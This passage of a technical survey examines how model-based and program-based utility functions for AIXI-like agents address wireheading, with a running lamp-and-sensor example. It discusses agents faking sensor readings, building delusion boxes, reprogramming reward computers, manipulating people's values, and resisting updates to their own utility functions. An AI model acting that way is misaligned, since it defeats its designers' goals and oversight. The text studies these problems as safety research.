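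His general explanation is that the agent maximises utility by sharpening the probabilities in the average, which requires accurate observations. This is true in his examples because both goals reward correct guesses. For a goal such as a lit lamp, a sharper belief has no value in itself, and the unreliable sensor left the expected utility of "repair" at 0.8. Observations help only if the agent can still act on them. Suppose it may attempt a second repair, but repairing a working lamp breaks it. With an accurate sensor, the agent tries again only after an "off" reading and succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Without a sensor, its best option is to stop after one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A goal defined on the lamp's state therefore removes the agent's reason to fake a reading, but the agent has reason to protect the sensor only while the readings can change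 what it does.

### Computing the utility

Although AIXI is uncomputable, Hibbard proves that a computer can calculate a utility function of his kind in a finite number of steps, under these assumptions:

- The model is a Markov decision process or a dynamic Bayesian network, so the sum over hidden-state histories is finite.
- The agent finds the model with a procedure that always finishes. The procedure may settle for a good model that isn't the most probable one.
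- The procedure that matches the goal to the model also always finishes, even if it finds no match.

In 2012, Hibbard knew of no algorithm that was certain to find the most probable program. His 2015 book gives one for programs that always halt. The agent first writes a program that lists the observations it has received. This program fits the history perfectly, so if it is $n$ bits long, it scores $2^{-n}$. Any longer program scores less because of its length alone, so the agent only has to check programs of at most $n$ bits.

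The result shows that the definition doesn't depend on infinite computation, but the method isn't practical because the number of programs to check grows exponentially with the length of the history. A list of just 100 bits allows up to about $10^{30}$ candidates. Hibbard accepts that a real agent would have to approximate both the search for a model and the planning that follows.

### Matching the goal to the model

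The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. According to Hibbard, if the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the goal can refer directly to the parts of a ready-made model. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based goal is impossible. Hibbard adds that other kinds of goals also require knowledge of the environment. A reward signal, for example, works only if the rewards accurately indicate what the agent should be doing, and a designer who knows that they do already knows a lot about the environment.

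The physical world falls between these extremes. Here the designer supplies specifications, such as text, pictures, recordings or mathematical descriptions, and the agent looks for matching structures in its model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when a person named John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find structures in its model that match John Smith and his health. If it finds no match or several, it fails or keeps learning until the match is clear. A match may also change as the model changes, which raises the separate problem of translating a goal from one model to another.

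Hibbard assumes a matching procedure exists and refers to research on recognising people and objects. Matching is easy in his two environments, because the specifications depend only on whether the agent can see a variable, and exactly one variable fits. A lamp is harder to match, because if the designer describes it as "whatever makes the sensor read 'on'", the cover fits as well as the lamp. Specifying it with pictures of lit lamps has the same weakness, since a photograph held in front of the camera also fits. A specification made only of sample observations can thus bring back the problem the hidden-state goal was supposed to solve.

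### Relying on the most probable model

Even a good specification is only as reliable as the model it refers to. Suppose the agent has learned about the lamp only through the sensor. In the true model, covering the sensor leaves the lamp off and produces a false reading, while in a rival model it switches the lamp on. Both models predict the same readings after every action, so the agent can't tell from its history which is true. The rival may even be shorter, because it needs no rule for a misleading sensor.

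If the rival is one bit shorter than the true model, it has probability 2/3 and the true model has 1/3. Hibbard's agent keeps only the rival, in which "cover" scores 1 and "repair" 0.8, so it covers the sensor. An agent that averaged over both models would score "cover" at 2/3 and "repair" at 0.8, so it would repair the lamp. In Hibbard's hidden-variable environment, the interrupted cycle gives the agent evidence against a rival of this kind, but the lamp example provides no such evidence.

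Hibbard examines when the most probable program is the true one. If actions are random, a rival program 10 bits longer than the true one has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking more probable at any given length of history. He also shows that if every candidate environment eventually settles into a single set of states under random actions, the most probable program will come to closely match the true one in how often each sequence of actions and observations occurs. But more data doesn't help choose between the two lamp models, because they predict the same frequencies even though they describe the lamp differently.

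In the hidden-variable environment, the agent could also wrongly learn that $a$ affects $s$ if the 1 percent reversals of $s$ happened to coincide with steps on which $a$ was true. Hibbard considers this very unlikely after long training, but an unlucky start can sometimes make the agent favor the wrong program permanently.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that his method needs an accurate model (wireheading is an agent's manipulation of its own reward). He replies that an agent with a bad model will run into much simpler trouble. For instance, if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while drying its hair. This is a fair point about accidents, but a model error may only make an agent with a goal on observations misjudge how to reach that goal, whereas for Hibbard's agent it also changes which outcomes count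 as good.

The natural remedy is to improve the model, and the utility function with it, as evidence comes in. Hibbard points out that the agent may resist. It chooses actions by its present, approximate utility function, and it may calculate that preventing the updates would score higher by that function. His result that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't choose to change its own utility function doesn't help here, because these updates are part of the agent's design, not its choice.

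### When the agent can change what people value

For goals less definite than one about a lamp, Hibbard wants an agent to learn what people value, because they can't write it down accurately themselves. In his design, one system first builds a model of the world, including its people, without acting on the world. It learns from the conversations that many separate assistants each have with a single person. Another agent then acts in the world and uses the finished model to evaluate possible futures. For each future, it has a simulated version of every person rate their experience from 0 to 1, and it averages the ratings.

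The people who supply the ratings are part of the environment, so the agent could raise its utility by altering them. Hibbard gives the example of an AI that operates on a person's brain so that the person is pleased with it whatever it does. Defining the utility function on hidden states doesn't prevent this, because even a perfectly accurate model would predict high ratings from the altered people.

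Hibbard's first solution is to have simulated versions of present people explore a simulation of the future and rate it. If the lamp's owner likes light now, the simulated owner gives a low rating to a future in which the agent has made the real owner love the dark. Hibbard also fixes the list of people, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new ones who are more easily satisfied. Anyone who dies stays on the list with a rating of 0, because dropping them would give the agent a reason to let dissatisfied people die.

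Permanently fixing the agent's values would be a different kind of disaster, which Hibbard compares to running today's world on the prejudices of past centuries. The agent therefore has to relearn people's values from time to time, but this brings back the conflict between its present utility function and the planned updates to it.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, looks for a compromise. The agent in this paper doesn't simulate long futures. It records how much value followed each of its past actions and learns to predict the value of the next one. If it measured that value by what people want after the action, it would have a reason to change them. Hibbard therefore uses the values people held just before the action and adds a test. For each later step $n$, the agent calculates

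$$\delta(n)=\text{rating by people at step }n-\text{rating by people just before the action}$$

Both ratings concern the same events, so a positive difference suggests that the action has made people easier to please. An action that fails the test gets a value of 0.

Hibbard offers three versions of the test. The strictest allows no positive difference at any later step. A milder version requires only that the differences sum to zero or less, and another gives later differences more weight to detect an upward trend. Suppose the owner's rating is 0.4 higher than before at the first step after the action and 0.4 lower at the next. The action fails the strictest version but passes the other two. If the order is reversed, the action passes only the version with the unweighted sum.

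None of these tests can separate manipulation from explanation. Teaching an owner that a lit staircase prevents accidents may make them rate light more highly, so the tests could give this action a value of 0. The tests also apply to past actions, while the agent has to predict which new actions would fail them. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will predict this correctly, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

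### Do capable agents have world models?

Hibbard gives his agent an explicit model on which a goal can be defined. Many systems learn a policy directly from experience, and it isn't obvious that they have such a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent's policy must contain one.

Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment whose rules don't change, in which the agent has at least two actions, can observe the state completely and can get from any state to any other. The agent's deterministic policy takes a goal as an input. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of up to $n$ simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success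 must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. They don't require the agent to have consistent preferences or to have learned in any particular way.

They then show how to estimate the probability $P$ of any transition, meaning that a certain action in one state leads to another, from the policy alone. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

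The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals. For a repair that works with probability 0.8 and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with 11 parts. With 101 parts, it is at most 0.06.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose, unlike in the original example, that the agent can see the lamp and switch it off again between repairs. It has to attempt ten repairs, and it can meet its goal in two ways. It can start with one action and then have at most $k$ repairs succeed, or start with another action and then have more than $k$ succeed. Its first action shows which bet it prefers. The probability of at most seven successes is 0.32, and the probability of at most eight is 0.62, so an optimal agent changes its bet when $k$ reaches 8. The change at 8 out of 10 indicates a success probability near 0.8. An imperfect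 agent may change its bet somewhat too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on $\delta$.

This method can miss rare events. With $\delta=0.1$ and 101 parts, the estimate for an event of probability 0.001 can be off by up to 0.0047, so the agent may be competent by this standard without having learned that the event is possible. An opportunity to tamper with a sensor could be such an event.

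The result also does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that must be met at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for these goals puts no limits on any single transition probability. If an agent chooses "repair" over "cover" to get the lamp lit at the next step, "repair" must be at least as likely to work, but either probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that faces the lamp problem only once therefore needs no world model to choose well.

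Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the method's average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average. The agents planned with an explicit learned model, although the method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model, but it is not independent evidence that agents without an explicit model develop an implicit one.

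For a model-based goal, the agent's own beliefs matter more than the true transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that their method can also recover these beliefs, with the same error bound, if the agent performs nearly as well as possible according to its own model. They claim only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

How much this helps Hibbard depends on what the recovered model includes. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in their class without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If the lamp and the sensor always agree in its environment, the agent may not have learned which one controls the other. The theorem also assumes that the set of states is given and that the agent can observe them. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have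 to learn about variables it can't observe, such as the lamp in the original example.

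## Goals defined on every program the world might be

Hibbard's agent computes utility from the single most probable model, so it can cover the lamp's sensor if a misleading model is one bit shorter than the true one. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, which suggests defining the goal on all of those programs. Anja Heinisch and Alex Mennen worked out how to do this in an exchange on the forum LessWrong in late 2012 and early 2013.

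### From rewards to a utility on the history

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch (2012) objected to AIXI's rewards for much the same reason as Dewey, and added that automating the rewards doesn't remove the problem. If a small box computes the reward and shows it on a screen, the agent has a reason to reprogram the box.

Heinisch's alternative is a utility function $u$ on the complete history $h=a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m$, where any reward $r$ is now part of the observation $o$. Let $q(a_{1:m})$ be the observations that program $q$ prints when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. A program fits $h$ if these are the observations in $h$, and the total weight of the programs that fit is

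$$\xi(h)=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Heinisch's agent then chooses

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}u(h)\,\xi(h)$$

If $u(h)$ is the sum of the rewards, the agent is again AIXI. Heinisch considers $u$ strictly safer than rewards but also strictly harder to specify, because the designer has to know it before the agent starts. A commenter replied that the agent would still have only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

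Mennen (2012) made a similar objection in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. Any penalties in $u$ for actions that look like tampering would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit every gap, and the formula doesn't help the designer write them.

### Moving the utility inside the sum

Mennen starts from the idea that the program the world runs on and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never observes. The utility function should therefore be $U(q,a_{1:m})$. This can't simply replace $u(h)$ in Heinisch's formula, because $q$ appears only inside the definition of $\xi(h)$ and is undefined where $u(h)$ stands.

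Mennen gets around this by rearranging AIXI's formula first. The maxima and the sums over observations stay the same, and only the expression to their right changes:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{1.}\quad (r_k+\ldots+r_m)\;\xi(h)\\
&\text{2.}\quad (r_k+\ldots+r_m)\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}\\
&\text{3.}\quad \sum_{q\text{ fits }h}(r_k+\ldots+r_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}\\
&\text{4.}\quad \sum_{q\text{ fits }h}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}
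\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 is AIXI, and line 2 writes out $\xi(h)$ as a sum of weights, one for each program that fits $h$. Line 3 multiplies each weight by the total reward before summing rather than after. The agent is still AIXI, because every program that fits $h$ produces the same rewards. But each term now pairs the total reward with a single program, so line 4 can replace that reward with a utility that depends on the program.

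Observations are still evidence about which program is running, and they determine which programs remain in the sum, but $U$ doesn't take them as an argument. The agent values them only if $U$ assigns value to that part of what the program does. Two programs that print identical observations can have different utilities, for instance if $U$ depends on what a program writes on a part of its tape that never affects its output. Mennen notes that Hay presented a similar formulation in 2005.

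### The lamp again

Suppose the agent is unsure whether the lamp's sensor works. It assigns a prior probability of 3/4 to the sensor being accurate, in which case the lamp is on, and the sensor reads "on", with probability 0.8. It assigns the remaining 1/4 to the sensor being stuck at "on" while the lamp is off. Mennen's programs are deterministic, so the accurate sensor needs two of them, one for each state of the lamp.

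| Program | Prior | Sensor | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate sensor, lit lamp | 0.60 | "on" | 1 |
| accurate sensor, dark lamp | 0.15 | "off" | 0 |
| stuck sensor, dark lamp | 0.25 | "on" | 0 |

An "on" reading rules out the program in the middle row. The other two have a total weight of 0.85, so the expected utility is 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71. After an "off" reading, the expected utility is 0.

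Hibbard's agent would compare the accurate sensor with the stuck one, find the accurate one more probable after "on", and discard the other. In the model it keeps, "on" always means the lamp is lit, so the agent calculates an expected utility of 1. If each agent could install a new lamp that works with probability 0.9, Mennen's agent would install it, since 0.9 is more than 0.71. Hibbard's agent would leave the old lamp in place and, judged by the probabilities both agents started with, lose about 0.19 in expected utility.

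### Why the two forms are equivalent

Mennen's utility functions express no more than Heinisch's, even though they can refer to things the agent never sees. Heinisch proved that for every $U$ on programs and actions there is a $u$ on histories that leads to the same choices, and vice versa.

To turn a history utility $u$ into a program utility, let $U(q,a_{1:m})$ be the value of $u$ for the history that $q$ produces in response to the actions $a_{1:m}$. Every program that fits $h$ then has utility $u(h)$, so line 4 equals $u(h)\,\xi(h)$, which is Heinisch's expression.

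For the other direction, define

$$u(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\xi(h)}$$

The denominator is never zero, because some program prints the observations in $h$. Multiplying $u(h)$ by $\xi(h)$ gives line 4. The two agents therefore assign the same number to every complete history. They apply the same maxima and sums to these numbers, so they choose the same actions.

The fraction $2^{-\ell(q)}/\xi(h)$ is the posterior probability of $q$, which is its probability given the history. So $u(h)$ is the average of the program-specific utilities, weighted by posterior probability. In the lamp example, $u(h)$ is 0.71 for "on" and 0 for "off".

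Heinisch and Mennen arrived at this formula by correcting each other in the comments on Mennen's post. Heinisch first suggested adding up the values of $U$ without weights. For the lamp, this would give $u(\text{"on"})=1+0=1$. Since "on" has probability 0.85, it would contribute 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 to the expected utility, as if the lamp were also lit when the sensor is stuck. Mennen answered that the sum needs the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. With the weights but no division, $u(\text{"on"})$ would be 0.6 and would contribute 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, because the probabilities would count twice. The final formula contributes 0.71 × 0.85 ≈ 0.6, which is the prior probability that the lamp is lit.

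The two forms lead to the same choices, but $u$ is harder to write because the $u$ that matches a given $U$ depends on the prior. If the stuck sensor had a prior of 1/2 instead of 1/4, $u(\text{"on"})$ would be 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, even though the goal would still be a lit lamp. A designer who writes $u$ directly has to work out in advance how probable every explanation of every history will be. Heinisch imagines designers who give high scores to actions they expect to save a damsel in distress, but their agent saves a princess in a Super Mario game. If the game had a posterior probability of 99 percent, the correct score for that history would be at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

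The lemma also limits what an observer can infer from behaviour. An agent that values an "on" reading at 0.71 for its own sake would react to the reading exactly like an agent that cares about the lamp.

### What the conversion costs

Converting $U$ into $u$ can make the utility function harder to compute. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising sequence of estimates that converges to its value. Each estimate is a lower bound, but there may be no way to compute how close it is to the value. The total weight $\xi(h)$ is lower semicomputable because a computer can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight as soon as it has printed the right observations. If $U$ is lower semicomputable and never negative, the sum in line 4 is also lower semicomputable.

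Estimates of the quotient in the formula for $u(h)$ usually don't rise steadily to their limit, because the numerator and denominator both rise. Suppose the search in the lamp example first finds the program with the accurate sensor and the lit lamp. The estimate of $u(\text{"on"})$ is then 0.6/0.6 = 1, and it falls to 0.71 when the search finds the stuck sensor. If the search finds the stuck sensor first, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.71. It converges either way, so $u$ is still limit computable, but no estimate is a guaranteed lower bound. Turning a history utility into a program utility doesn't lose such lower bounds, and Heinisch tentatively preferred Mennen's form for this reason.

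Wyeth and Hutter note that conditioning on evidence often destroys lower semicomputability in their generalised AIXI too. They also count Mennen's and Hibbard's proposals among its special cases. The lemma supports this for Mennen's agent with a finite lifetime, since a utility that depends on finitely many steps meets their continuity condition. But their proof that the agent's expected utility is lower semicomputable assumes that $u$ is lower semicomputable, and a $u$ converted from $U$ generally isn't.

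Mennen's agent can avoid the problem by never computing $u$. It compares plans by $u(h)\,\xi(h)$, and multiplying by $\xi(h)$ cancels the division in $u(h)$. The problem remains for anyone who wants to know the utility of a single history.

Neither form gives an agent that a computer could run exactly. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, show that AIXI isn't limit computable. They also show that, for any chosen margin, some policy within that margin of the best expected reward is limit computable. Since AIXI is a special case of both Heinisch's and Mennen's agents, no general method can compute either kind of agent in the limit.

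### Would the agent build a delusion box?

Mennen claims that an agent of this kind will not wirehead. If $U$ correctly detects whether the lamp is lit, covering the sensor scores 0 in every program where the lamp stays dark, whatever the sensor reads. The agent therefore gains nothing from a false reading.

Heinisch replied that this solves the problem only if the designer can specify which programs contain delusion boxes, and that this is the same problem in different words. Mennen thought AIXI could handle it fairly easily, because AIXI considers both the original program and any program that imitates its messages to the agent while doing something else in the background. This is true of the agent's beliefs, but Heinisch was concerned about the utility function, which has to return the right number for each program.

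Heinisch later argued that a universal agent with a "well-specified" utility function doesn't choose to build a delusion box. The proof assumes that a single action $a^*$, available only at the last step, builds a box in some programs and not in others. Let $B$ be the set of programs in which it does. The designer has identified $B$ and given $a^*$ a utility of 0 in all of them, so its expected utility is

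$$\sum_{q\notin B}P(q\mid h)\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_{m-1}a^*)$$

The agent takes $a^*$ only if its benefits in the programs without a box make it at least as good as every other action.

This rules out building a box for the sake of false readings, but the agent could still build one by accident. Suppose the agent finds an unmarked switch. It thinks the switch turns on the lamp with probability 0.9 and covers the sensor with probability 0.1. Flipping the switch has an expected utility of 0.9 and repairing the lamp has 0.8, so the agent flips the switch despite the risk of covering its sensor. If the switch had only a 0.7 probability of turning on the lamp, the agent would repair the lamp instead.

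Most of the difficulty is in making the utility function "well-specified". The designer has to recognise a delusion box in every program that might be the world, including programs nobody has thought of. 0 also has to be the lowest possible utility. If the goal were to minimise hours of darkness, with each dark hour worth −1, 0 would be the highest possible utility, and the agent would have a reason to build the box.

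If $U$ detects the lamp correctly, it needs no penalty for boxes, and the penalty could do harm. An agent that covers the sensor of a lit lamp to keep out dust would score 0, although the lamp is on. If $U$ can't detect the lamp, the designer probably can't rely on it to detect boxes either.

### Programs selected for their predictions

Even if the designer knows exactly what the goal is about, $U$ still has to find it inside programs that AIXI selects only for predicting observations. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference website about AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined fairly precisely as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent sees the world through a webcam, we can interpret a program's output, because it has to match the stream of bits from the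 webcam. But we don't know how to interpret the rest of the program. Even if it models every atom in the world, we have no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

In an extreme case from Arbital, a program might predict the webcam's output by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, then giving that civilisation a reason to predict the agent's observations. To count the real diamonds, $U$ would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and search its thoughts for a concept like "diamond". Even then, this would work only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was.

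The lamp example has the same problem on a smaller scale. A program can list what the sensor will read after each action without representing a lamp. If this program is 10 bits shorter than one that includes a lamp and makes the same predictions, it has 1,024 times the weight, and no observation will change that ratio. $U$ still has to return a number for it. If that number is the same for every action, the program doesn't affect which action is best, and the agent acts as if it were certain that there is a lamp.

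That would be a tolerable result if the remaining programs represented the lamp correctly. But in the rival model from the previous section, covering the sensor lights the lamp. Averaging protects the agent when the rival is one bit shorter than the true model. When the rival is three bits shorter, its probability is 8/9, so "cover" scores 0.89 and "repair" only 0.8, and the agent covers the sensor. No later reading can correct the mistake, because both models predict the same readings.

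The designer could try to allow only programs that $U$ can evaluate. Arbital considers AIXI-atomic, an agent whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, with a fixed rule for how light in each universe reaches the webcam. $U$ can count the diamonds in every such hypothesis. But the real universe isn't made of classical atoms. Once the agent has seen enough quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what this would lead the agent to do in our universe.

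Arbital describes a less restrictive idea, which it calls a transparent prior. The hypotheses could still explain every computable sequence of observations, but they would be written in a language whose parts have known meanings. In a dynamic Bayesian network, for example, $U$ could search for the cause of a picture of a diamond. This might also fail, because the most natural network for a complicated environment could be one that simulates some other program, which in turn simulates the environment.

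A commenter on Arbital's article thinks the problem arises only because the diamond example leads people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. An agent could instead learn what "diamond" means from its perceptions, as it would have to when learning a language, and the meaning would then adjust as its beliefs about physics changed. The commenter still accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem. Learning from perceptions would avoid fixing the model in advance, but it wouldn't help with the two lamp models, because the agent's perceptions are the same in both.

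The true world might also be missing from the agent's hypotheses, because it is uncomputable or too large for a practical version of the agent to simulate. The agent could still predict its observations well with an approximate hypothesis, but that hypothesis can be wrong about the things the goal refers to. If a lamp's sensor is stuck at "on", the hypothesis that the lamp is always lit predicts every reading correctly, even if the lamp is always off.

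*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a post on LessWrong, defends leaving out uncomputable worlds. It requires that an agent be able to evaluate its utility function on every reality it can conceive, and a computable agent can't do this directly for an uncomputable reality. In the post's example, an agent finds an alien artefact that may be a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The agent could test the artefact by looking for proofs that particular programs stop or run forever and comparing them with its answers. These tests use only computable steps, even though no computer program could do everything a halting oracle does. This is a good reason for a computable agent to work with computable hypotheses, but it doesn't make the utilities it calculates from them correct.

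## When expected utility is undefined or the model stops predicting

For AIXI and its utility-based variants, expected utility is a sum over infinitely many programs, so it may not have a finite value. In that case the agent has no basis for choosing between "repair" and "cover".

### Unbounded utility

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed numbers. A goal such as "as many hours of light as possible" is unbounded, because there is no greatest number of hours. Suppose a meter counts the hours and the agent's utility is the highest number the meter ever shows. A 100-bit program that makes the meter show $10^{100}$ has a prior weight of about $10^{-30}$, so it adds about $10^{70}$ to the expected utility. A slightly longer program can print a far larger number, so the utilities can grow much faster than the weights shrink.

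*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) analyzes a simple setting in which an agent sends a number to an unknown function and gets a number back. The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits its data. The paper proves that a computable utility function on the results then has finite expected values if and only if it is bounded.

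The later theorem of de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers agents that act again and again. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and there is a computable lower bound on that probability. Solomonoff-like priors meet this condition.
- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of observations.
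- For every number $m$, a program can find a finite string of observations that continues the history so far and guarantees a utility above $m$.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also unbounded from below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined for every policy.

The proof builds a series of environments whose utilities outrun their improbability:

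1. Put all programs that compute a number in a list, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints. Many programs never print anything, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so $B$ is uncomputable. It also exceeds every computable function $f$ infinitely often. If it didn't, $f(n)+c$ would be greater than $B(n)$ for some constant $c$ and every $n$. But some program in the list, at position $m$, prints $f(m)+c$, so $B(m)$ is at least that large, which is a contradiction.
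2. Turn each program $k$ that prints a number into an environment. This environment first repeats the agent's observations so far. It then runs program $k$, and if the result is $g$, it produces observations worth at least $g$, whatever the agent does.
3. The prior gives this environment at least some computable probability $p_k$. Let $R(n)$ be the largest value of $1/p_k$ among the first $n$ programs, rounded up. $R$ is computable too.
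4. By step 1, $B(n)$ exceeds $R(n)$ infinitely often. Each time, the environment built from the program that prints $B(n)$ has a utility of at least $B(n)$ and a probability of at least $1/R(n)$. It therefore adds at least 1 to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't converge.

More evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit everything the agent has observed. When other hypotheses are ruled out, the probability of these environments stays the same or rises.

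De Blanc considers the second assumption the most questionable. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, but not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem doesn't apply directly to goals defined over hidden states or programs, though de Blanc suspects the argument extends to some of them.

For Mennen's utility on programs, step 2 needs only a procedure that takes any number $g$ and writes a program that fits the history and has a utility of at least $g$. If utility is the total number of hours of light, the program can print ordinary observations while simulating a lamp, far out of the agent's reach, that burns for $g$ hours. Defining an unbounded goal on the world instead of the observations therefore doesn't ensure that its expected utility is defined.

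De Blanc lists other ways to avoid this problem. One is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's observations. This length is unbounded, but if the prior gives the $i$-th program a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$, its expected value is finite, because the length grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $i$. But few designers would want an agent that values only complicated observations. Another is to have the agent consider fewer environments, but then it might be unable to learn the true one.

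The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, which always has a finite expected value. But adding a bound changes the goal. If $n$ hours of light have utility $n/(n+100)$, then 900 hours have utility 0.9 and no number of hours has utility above 1, so the agent prefers 900 certain hours to an 89 percent chance of a billion. A bound also doesn't guarantee sensible choices. If the bound is $10^{100}$, the 100-bit program above can still add $10^{70}$ to the expected utility, and programs like it would determine almost everything the agent does.

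### An agent that always waits

Even with a bounded utility function, an agent that lives forever may have no best policy. Hutter deals with long lifetimes by letting the agent at step $k$ plan only as far as some much later step $m_k$. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen objects that a utility function on everything that happens should not leave out the actions after $m_k$. Mennen's agent therefore plans for its whole infinite future. It takes the action with the highest value of

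$$\sup_p\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}U(q,a_{1:\infty})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $p$ ranges over the policies that agree with the past and take that action next, and $a_{1:\infty}$ is the endless sequence of actions that results when policy $p$ interacts with program $q$. The supremum ($\sup$) is the smallest number that no policy exceeds. It is a maximum if some policy reaches it.

Mennen uses an example to show why the difference matters. At each step, an agent can wait or act. If it first acts at step $n$, its utility is $1-1/n$, and if it never acts, its utility is 0. In the lamp example, the agent might get only one attempt at a repair but have as long as it likes to prepare.

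Acting is worth 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. But the supremum for waiting is 1 at every step, because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by acting later. So it always waits and ends up with 0.

A limited planning horizon doesn't necessarily help. If the horizon is fixed at step 100, the agent acts at step 100 and gets 0.99. But when the horizon moves forward with the agent, the best plan is always to act at the last step within it, which the agent never reaches.

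### The continuity condition

Mennen repairs the formula by requiring that whenever a series of action sequences converges to a sequence $a$, their utilities converge to the utility of $a$. The series converges to $a$ if, at every step, all but finitely many of its sequences take the same action as $a$. The example violates this requirement on $U$. The sequences "act at step 10", "act at step 100", "act at step 1,000" and so on converge to "always wait", because at any given step all but finitely many of them wait. Their utilities converge to 1, but always waiting has utility 0.

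If $U$ is bounded and meets the condition, the agent reaches the supremum. The proof first shows that the agent's policy is the limit of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum, and then that the limit's expected utility equals the supremum. For each program, continuity makes the utilities of these policies converge to that of the limit, but convergence may be much slower for some programs than for others. Mennen therefore sets aside the programs for which convergence is slowest. Since these have very little total weight and $U$ is bounded, they can change the expected utility only slightly.

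Discounting is one way to make the example continuous. If each step of delay also reduces the utility by a tenth, acting at step $n$ has utility $0.9^n(1-1/n)$. As $n$ grows, this approaches 0, which is the utility of never acting. The utility is 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the agent acts at step 4.

With finitely many possible actions, continuity means that what happens after some late enough step can change the utility only by as little as we like. This excludes several natural goals:

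- "Light the lamp at some point, no matter when." Suppose a repair always works. Acting at any step is worth 1, and never acting is worth 0. The best policy is obvious, but the formula gives acting and waiting the same score of 1 at every step. An agent that breaks the tie in favor of waiting never lights the lamp.
- "Never let the lamp go out." The later a failure occurs, the more the history resembles one without any failure, but its utility stays at 0. This goal causes no trouble when the agent can keep the lamp lit by choosing to, so the condition excludes more than it has to.
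- "Keep the lamp lit for as large a share of all time as possible." No finite number of steps affects this share, so the utility depends entirely on the infinitely distant future.

Wyeth and Hutter use almost the same example as Mennen and require utility functions on histories to be continuous. They show that an optimal policy then always exists, because any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence whose action after each history eventually stops changing. These final actions define a policy. If the values of the policies in the sequence approach the best possible value, continuity ensures that this policy achieves it.

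For goals that fail the condition, Mennen suggests that the agent choose a tiny number $\varepsilon$ at step 1, pick any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, and follow it forever. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent could commit to acting at step 101, which is worth just over 0.99. It has to keep that commitment, because if it chose again at step 101, it could find a later step that is slightly better.

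### Models that stop predicting

The universal prior is a semimeasure because some of its programs stop printing observations. The probability that is missing after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is the semimeasure loss:

$$L(ha)=1-\sum_o\nu(o\mid ha)$$

Here $\nu$ gives the probabilities of the environment's next input, including any reward. If $\nu$ assigns 0.5 to "on" and 0.2 to "off", the loss is 0.3.

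We can't simply remove the programs that stop, because no algorithm can identify all of them. Semimeasures also have an advantage over ordinary probability distributions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that the class of semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below contains universal members. Each of these gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. A universal predictor can therefore belong to the same class as the hypotheses it considers.

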